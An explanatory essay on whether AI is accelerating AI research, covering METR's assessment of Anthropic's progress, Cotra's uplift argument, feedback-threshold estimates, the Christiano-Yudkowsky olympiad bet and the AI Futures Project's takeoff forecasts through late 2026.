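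METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

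Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, so the redactions limit outside checking more than they change the result. Bot Mutiny also reports two points about METR's independence. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions.

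Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

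The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. For a forecast of the final stage, whether the speed-up will keep growing matters much more than the difference between 1.9 and 2.0.

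METR names several ways it could be wrong. The historical rate of progress may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look like an acceleration. Anthropic's models also get nearly everything right on more and more benchmarks, so the scores are becoming less useful for comparing them. On the other hand, full automation may be closer than METR thinks. All the figures concern tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how far the gains extend to less clear-cut work.

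### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in four steps that a doubling implies AI is helping individual researchers much more than twofold. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before because of AI. This assumes that METR's central estimate is right and that AI is responsible for nearly all of the acceleration.
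2. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so all of the extra speed comes from software. If software used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, it now has to grow three times as fast for the total to double. If it supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
3. Better software requires both research labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that an increase in one can make up for a shortage of the other (a σ of 1). Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so software that improves 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. This step also assumes that experiment compute has not started to grow faster.
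4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human staff are growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide a larger and larger uplift just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold.

The standard equation gives a similar answer for the last step. Suppose software efficiency used to triple each year and has now grown 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is then about 2.3 times as high as it would have been on the old trend. With a β of 0.25, this makes the same research effort about 19% less productive. Researchers would need about 1.5 times as much labour to compensate, which raises the uplift they need from 6.25-fold to a little over ninefold.

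Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, in which to read, think, write and do everything else. This differs from giving every researcher nine assistants, who would duplicate work and need supervision. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The argument greatly magnifies any error in the first step. The table applies steps two and three to different overall speed-ups, assuming that software previously accounted for half of all progress.

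| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore consistent with an uplift anywhere from negligible to more than twentyfold. The third step is also sensitive to labour's share of research effort. If that share is a third, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires an 8-fold to 27-fold uplift. If it is two thirds, a 3-fold to 5-fold uplift is enough.

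If labour and experiment compute are strong complements, the argument fails. With a σ of 0.5, for example, no amount of extra labour could make software improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR's central estimate is right, either compute limits research less than a σ of 0.5 implies, or AI is also helping researchers learn more from each experiment.

Cotra supports her estimate with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say internal models raise their productivity about twelvefold. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three and people are poor judges of their own productivity. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each new model speeds up research compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

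### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Two months before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of this balance. They defined self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up with human labour and compute held fixed. In their model, it requires that

returns to R&D × productivity gain per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

One estimate puts the returns to R&D, r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute available to them had all been roughly tripling each year.

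The 6.5 is the number of ECI points that models gain when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which is about 4.5 points per doubling. The researchers took the 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect on capability as more compute.

The remaining term is how much research productivity rises with each ECI point. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

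At the threshold, doubling efficiency raises ECI by 4.5 points, those points double research effort, and the extra effort doubles efficiency again. If each point adds less than 15% to research effort, each round produces a smaller gain than the last.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear productivity gain from AI, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

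The researchers think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only labour, while research effort includes experiments too. If labour makes up half of research effort, a fourfold uplift in labour only doubles the effort, and the gain falls to about 4% per point.

### Fast progress below the threshold

Anthropic can be progressing twice as fast even if its feedback is below the threshold, because the threshold applies to a company that has stopped adding people and chips, and Anthropic is still adding both. If it stopped, a gain of 9% per point would make each doubling of efficiency take about a third longer than the last, even if researchers never got in one another's way.

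Feedback too weak to sustain itself still multiplies a company's progress while the company keeps growing. The feedback strength here is 9% times 6.5, or 0.585, which multiplies each software improvement by 1/(1 − 0.585), or about 2.4. Under the standard equation, software progress would eventually settle at about 2.4 times the rate that human researchers and experiment compute could sustain alone. Growth in training compute would raise that rate further, because more training compute also makes the AI better at research.

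Strong feedback that is not self-sustaining might therefore produce the doubling that METR measured, but so would the early stage of a self-sustaining acceleration. One year of data is not enough to determine which is happening.

METR's public figures measure how fast capability is rising, not how much each point contributes to research, so they do not directly change the 9%. Cotra's estimate provides an indirect test. A tenfold uplift over the same 16 points would be a gain of 15% per point, which is at the threshold. But Anthropic's models have improved since Opus 4.8, so the tenfold uplift covers more than 16 points. Over 25 points, it would be about 10% per point. If labour is half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, a tenfold uplift in labour increases effort only 3.2 times. That is about 7% per point over 16 points, or 5% over 25, both below the threshold.

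These averages could hide a recent rise. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift in April and about twelvefold in November. If models gained fewer than about seven points in between, the uplift rose by more than 15% per point. If labour is half of research effort, the gain would have to come within three or four points to reach the same rate. The comparison is weak because both figures are self-reports and staff gave them in different ways. Still, Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

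The conclusion that feedback falls short is at least as sensitive to r. If software now improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, while research inputs still triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, below the 9%. But inputs have probably been growing faster too, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

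METR's result makes it more likely that the feedback has strengthened since the period on which the 9% figure is based, but it does not show that the feedback has become self-sustaining. The most helpful figures would be the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies, the share of research spending that goes to each input, and the share of technical advances that come from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish all three. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

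### Time horizons and reported uplift

Growth in time horizons has also sped up. METR previously estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. But it forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending and companies can no longer increase spending on it so quickly.

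Epoch AI likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress even if AI systems do none of the research, so these trends are weak evidence on whether AI is accelerating its own development. Higher scores may also translate imperfectly into useful work. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

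Surveys measure AI's contribution more directly, but people tend to overestimate it. In one METR trial, AI made experienced programmers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers, whose median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also reported a threefold gain in speed, which METR expects to exceed the gain in value. When identically worded questions covered different dates, they estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The upward trend is probably more reliable than the level.

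Anthropic's fourfold figure has the same weakness. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that the company would do just as well if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as many hours. The article describes an effect this large as very unlikely. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

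Records of finished work avoid some of these problems:

- In the second quarter of 2026, according to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that it nevertheless implies more than a twofold uplift for researchers from coding agents alone, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.
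- Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) covers 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. AI judges estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. On 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, the answer was more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.
- By mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports. Before June they had worked less than the human staff.

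OpenAI's data also show that its agents still rely on people. High-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so AI was not the only possible cause. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to grow as fast as these figures.

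### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI makes researchers much more productive, discoveries should eventually come faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares public records from before and after January 2026, using data that AI agents collected and METR staff checked as best they could.

The clearest change is in computer security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. New vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products were becoming known at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate. But one database recorded a 45% rise in new vulnerabilities over half a year and only a 10% rise in those that attackers had exploited. Exploitation can lag behind discovery, so the gap may close.

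Mathematics had probably accelerated too. New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though METR warns that more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

Acceleration was least evident in the records closest to AI research. METR followed seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the strength of a chess program and the time needed to train a small language model, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. AI contributed five improvements to the language-model record, but these made up only a small share of the total gain. METR suggests that people may have spent less money on applying AI to these problems, that AI may be less suited to them, or that companies may be keeping their best results secret.

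One of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since fallen sharply. It measures how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered the record by only 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024, to about 2.371. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes the AI-generated result that lowered it to 2.25. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken roughly 700 years. Such results concern extremely large tables and need not make AI training cheaper, but the lack of a visible trend in August was a poor guide to what AI would do in October.

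### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a prediction that would test their disagreement about takeoff. In late 2021 they settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their final probabilities as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four competitions from 2022 to 2025.

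Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky had given success a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so a success would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, while a failure would earn Christiano only about an eighth of a bit. Someone who began by trusting both equally would favour Yudkowsky two to one after a success, but would favour Christiano by only about 1.1 to one after a failure.

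Yudkowsky won when systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Each system solved five of the six problems and missed the hardest. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that only Google had officially entered and that the organisers certified its result.

The result depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports difficulty ratings of 5 to 25 for the five solved problems and 50 for the sixth. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below. Earlier AI systems had already solved problems at least as hard as those five. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have missed the gold-medal standard, and Yudkowsky would then have lost the bet.

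Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than gradual scaling. But he also said that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people were working on theorem proving. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question for long. When a commenter objected that doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky would be far too strong a reaction, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's view much.

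The bet was about when AI would reach a milestone, and someone could expect the milestone early and still expect a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky had first named predictions closer to the real dispute, including a doubling of the world economy within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but such a bet is hard to settle. He suggested that Yudkowsky should win if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, though by then neither of them would have much time left to benefit from winning.

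### Observations that would separate the views

Both views predict that AI will improve quickly, so evidence that it is doing so does not by itself favour the abrupt view. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano expected AI's ability to improve AI without human help to rise smoothly. METR's "signs of life" fit both such a rise and an early stage of the explosion Yudkowsky expects. The two views differ on how quickly the rest of the rise follows, and on how much the economy changes first because of weaker AI.

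AI revenue provides some early evidence about the speed of an economic takeoff. In the simple economy described earlier, a slow takeoff requires AI output to grow no more than about threefold a year. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had been growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. If growth stays that high, the economy will not double over four years before it doubles in one, because AI revenue will become large too late. But growth may well slow once Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, makes up most of the total.

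Defining an acceleration before it happens also helps. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. The doubling at Anthropic is both slower and shorter than that definition requires.

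Feedback can be measured sooner than growth in world output, but only if companies cooperate. In the most direct test, a company would stop adding staff and compute for a while and see whether progress still speeds up. As an easier substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

| Future observation | View it would support | Reason |
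|---|---|---|
| World output grows by more than 10% a year for several years while people still direct most AI research | Gradual | Weaker AI is transforming the economy first |
| World output grows by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before | Abrupt | The economy has skipped most of the ramp |
| AI revenue passes $1 trillion a year before AI can do AI research without people | Gradual | Incomplete automation is already very valuable |
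| A company fully automates its AI research while AI revenue is below 1% of world output | Abrupt | Research feedback has outrun economic impact |
| Each new ECI point raises research productivity by well over 15%, and r stays near 1 | Abrupt | The feedback can sustain itself |
| The productivity gain per ECI point falls as models improve | Gradual | Ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them |
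| Progress keeps speeding up at a company that holds staff and compute fixed | Abrupt | AI alone is driving the acceleration |
| Progress slows at a company that holds staff and compute fixed | Gradual | The feedback still depends on growing inputs |
| A new kind of algorithm matches the best models with a thousandth of their training compute | Abrupt | Capability could jump without new chips |
| Progress speeds up only on tasks with answers that are easy to check | Neither clearly | It delays both broadly capable AI and the economic effects of weaker AI |
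| Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old rate | Both | Feedback above or below the threshold could produce this |
| Other companies report a similar doubling | Both | It would confirm METR's measurement but not show what follows |
| AI proves more famous theorems, or writes a larger share of companies' code | Both | Each view expects AI to become a capable researcher |

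## Does the forecast need a model of how cognition scales?

Most of the observations that could distinguish the two views are still in the future, so forecasters have to extrapolate from today's measurements. Some extend a measured trend. Others use a cognitive scaling model, which relates compute and algorithmic efficiency to an AI's ability, and that ability to how much research the AI gets done.

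Many models of AI improving AI, including the standard equation, only count copies of equally good AI researchers. Alan Chan and colleagues estimate the size of such a workforce in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also treats every copy as one expert, so it cannot show what would happen if the next model were better than any expert.

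### More researchers or smarter ones

Better software can give a company more AI researchers by making them cheaper to run, or smarter ones by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues derive the same condition, r > 1, in both cases by assuming that research output rises in proportion to A when AI gets smarter, just as it would with more copies. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

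The condition changes without that assumption. Suppose each doubling of A is worth 2^θ times as much research labour, where θ (theta) is 1 in the standard equation. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(θλ−β), and progress accelerates if

θ × r > 1

The table applies this to Chan and colleagues' figures. Their λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 are averages from three fields of AI. Their figure of four and a half months for the first doubling comes from a separate estimate of how quickly better software makes training more efficient. The middle row is their own result.

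| θ | Research labour gained when A doubles | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | Never, because progress slows slightly |
| 1 | 2 times | About 17 months |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | About 8 months |

The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the 17 months become about three years. In either case, the forecast depends heavily on θ, which nobody has measured.

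Chan and colleagues suggest that θ may be above 1 because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. But θ could be below 1 if a much smarter researcher still had to run nearly as many experiments.

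Tadepalli replaces the single quantity A with two: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. In his model the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so an AI that can do half of them can raise research output at most sixfold, however much compute it has. For an AI that can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold.

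Capability alone is not enough either. If a company's chips can supply only as much work as its human staff, research output can at most double, even if AI can do nearly every task. Making AI capable of more tasks only divides the same computing power among more tasks.

An explosion in this model therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both efficiency and the limit set by the tasks that only people can do. Whichever improves more slowly determines whether progress accelerates.

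Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests to estimate how fast capability improves. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He counts only the 46% of time-horizon growth that one study attributes to software. On these figures, doubling research effort raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold, far more than necessary, but raises efficiency only about 2.1-fold, barely above the threshold.

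Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. One published estimate implies that AI gets about three times as efficient each year, while another, which excludes gains that depend on larger training runs, implies growth of only 9% a year.

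In Chan and colleagues' equation, a θ above 1 makes an explosion possible at a lower r. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires growing capability, though AI seems to be meeting that requirement comfortably. The models differ because Tadepalli's includes tasks that AI cannot yet do, while Chan and colleagues' starts after full automation.

Tadepalli's model still counts copies within each task, where doing the work twice as well is equivalent to doing it at half the cost. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would therefore count only as a more efficient AI. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. The model also omits the compute used for experiments and never reaches full automation, so it is of little use for forecasting the last part of the final stage, where forecasters disagree most.

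### Why past rates might not carry over

The argument that a forecast needs a cognitive scaling model has four premises:

1. In the final stage, AI does a growing share of AI research, and its ability keeps changing.
2. This has no precedent, because people did the research behind every past technology.
3. A rate of progress from the past applies to the final stage only if the new cause makes no difference, or if forecasters know how much difference it makes.
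4. To know how much difference it makes, they need to know how compute and algorithms produce ability, and how ability produces research.

Solar panels show why it matters what causes a trend when using it to forecast. Their price has fallen fairly steadily over time, and also by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Both patterns give the same forecast while production grows steadily. If factories stopped making panels, a forecaster would expect prices to keep falling only if they extended the trend over time rather than the trend in production.

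The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about METR's time horizons. A straight line through past data doesn't account for the possibility that money, chips and staff will grow more slowly than they do now, which would slow the trend, or that AI will speed up research, which would accelerate it.

The second premise was stronger a few years ago. AI has now contributed to AI research for at least a year, so the latest measurements already include some of its effect and are a better guide to 2027 than the history of ships and bridges. But they cover only AI that is still worse than the best human researchers at some important parts of the work, and the argument fully applies again once AI is better than all of them.

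### Can trends do the job alone?

Forecasters have often extended trends successfully without understanding them. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. The AI Futures Project thinks such forecasts have a surprisingly good record. However, Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988, and his first prediction was 2010.

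Extrapolating revenue requires even less theory. In December 2025, the revenue of the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of today's world economy, at the end of 2031. The Project gives this calculation some weight but points out that every earlier technology boom eventually levelled off.

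Simple extrapolation has recently underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, but she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

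Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports making a similar error in March 2025, when his figures for what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued were too low. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress even more. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen.

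We would expect errors in this direction if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but a new training method could also have steepened the trend.

Forecasters who extend a trend must also choose what to measure, and that choice can introduce a theory without their noticing. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. If that relationship holds, a steady rise of 15 points a year appears as a straight line on a chart of ECI scores and as exponential growth on a chart of revenue. Anyone who extends either trend assumes that it will keep its present shape.

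The measure may also be a poor guide to how AI performs on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that, at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as either. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October, so AI may be improving more slowly on real work than on METR's tests, rather than at the same rate from a lower level.

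### Can a measured elasticity replace a theory?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research productivity rises with each ECI point, without explaining why it rises. Similarly, an engineer can measure how far a spring stretches under different weights without knowing anything about the structure of steel.

Tadepalli thinks this approach requires fewer assumptions than his own, while his makes better use of historical data. It is also enough to estimate whether AI's feedback can currently sustain itself.

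It is less useful for predicting how long the final stage will last, because the effect of each ECI point may change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's report that each point has recently been adding more to software research than earlier points did. It also extends this change into the future, but that requires assuming how long the change will continue, since nobody can measure what a point adds at levels of ability that no AI has reached.

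### Can a flexible model support any belief?

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the physicist and blogger titotal argues that the timelines model behind *AI 2027* has neither strong conceptual justification nor a good fit to existing data, and says physicists want at least one of these before anyone bases decisions on a model. Because titotal thinks precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident, the critique offers no alternative forecast and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters reply that they never asked people to trust the model completely and that they also use other evidence.

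A model with many adjustable numbers can be made to agree with almost any belief. The AI Futures Project's own record gives some support to this worry:

- The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.
- In December 2025, the Project's new model gave a much later date for full coding automation, more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence.
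- Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought full coding automation would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, his estimate at the time, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.
- In August 2026, three forecasters who shared the model gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for the Automated Coder. Their 90th percentiles ranged from 2030 to 2070.

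One advantage of such models is that other people can find the number that was wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts how Davidson's 2023 model moved Cotra's median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043 by adding AI's contribution to research. Both dates now look late. But according to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when it uses the actual growth in compute and algorithms, so its inputs may have been worse than its equations.

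Nobody can correct an intuition this way. But anyone can make a failed model fit the outcome by changing its inputs afterwards, so a model deserves credit mainly for what it predicted beforehand.

### How the AI Futures Project's models work

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides takeoff into steps between four milestones. A superhuman coder does the work of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) does the work of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and cost. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human researcher, and artificial superintelligence is far better than the best person at every cognitive task.

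For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without help from AI, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need ten years for a step and AI made progress twenty times as fast throughout, the step would take six months. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

This forecast depends directly on judgements about how far apart the milestones are. It has no formula for how much ability a given amount of compute produces. The AI Futures Model, which the Project introduced in December 2025, has one and works in four steps:

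1. **Effective compute.** The model projects how fast effective compute grows, and forecasters estimate how much of it the Automated Coder requires. At first they did this by extending METR's time horizons. In August 2026 they added two other methods, based on AI revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.
2. **Coding automation.** As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the programming. Researchers can set up experiments faster, but a limited supply of experiment compute reduces the benefit.
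3. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A researcher with better taste makes more progress with the same number of experiments. Lifland estimates that the best researcher at a company has about four times the taste of the median one. AI reaches the SAR milestone when it can match the best.
4. **Feedback.** Faster research raises algorithmic efficiency, and therefore effective compute, which improves AI's coding and taste again.

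This is a cognitive scaling model because it includes research taste, which lets AI get better at research without adding more copies. Taste also largely determines what happens after the SAR milestone, when faster coding helps little because a shortage of compute holds up experiments. For each doubling of capability to take less time than the last, taste usually has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. In some simulations it does, and superintelligence follows within months, while in others progress stops accelerating until the company gets more chips.

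Evidence about taste has started to appear. In August, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research problems with checkable answers. Two of the three forecasters used this work in estimating how quickly taste improves. But the results provide little evidence about how taste improves beyond the human range, where that improvement most affects the length of takeoff.

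The August update also added training runs to the simulation, because a company has to train an AI model before it can benefit from most software improvements. This lowered the forecast's probability of a very fast takeoff.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also described a much simpler method that needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that AI could replace human programmers once the speed-up reached twentyfold. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the method forecasts May 2028.

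Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and programmers' uplift all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the main inputs to all three himself. Although he says he didn't calculate the results before choosing the inputs, his general sense of how close the milestone was could still have influenced each guess.

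### The November 2026 miss

For most of 2026, *AI 2027* seemed to have been too early. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. In August, the forecasters raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%.

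Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues inferred from its figures that AI progress there was about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

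The new model had therefore done worse than the scenario on this measure. The miss concerned the model's assumption that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, which was largely why it gave later dates when the Project introduced it in December 2025.

The miss is less clear-cut because METR's measurement is uncertain. If Anthropic's progress had sped up only 1.3-fold in total, AI's share would have been much less surprising. But if the central estimate is right, the miss should considerably reduce confidence in the model. Suppose someone thought the model was 90% likely to be sound, and that a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold had a 30% chance if it wasn't. After seeing such a speed-up, they should think the model is only about 55% likely to be sound.

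In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all of the post's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's report was the largest single reason they revised their dates. The post compares several ways of turning that report into a date.

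| Method | What it assumes | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Progress continues at its recent rate without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Reported uplift | Staff's estimates of their own productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic keeps automating research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
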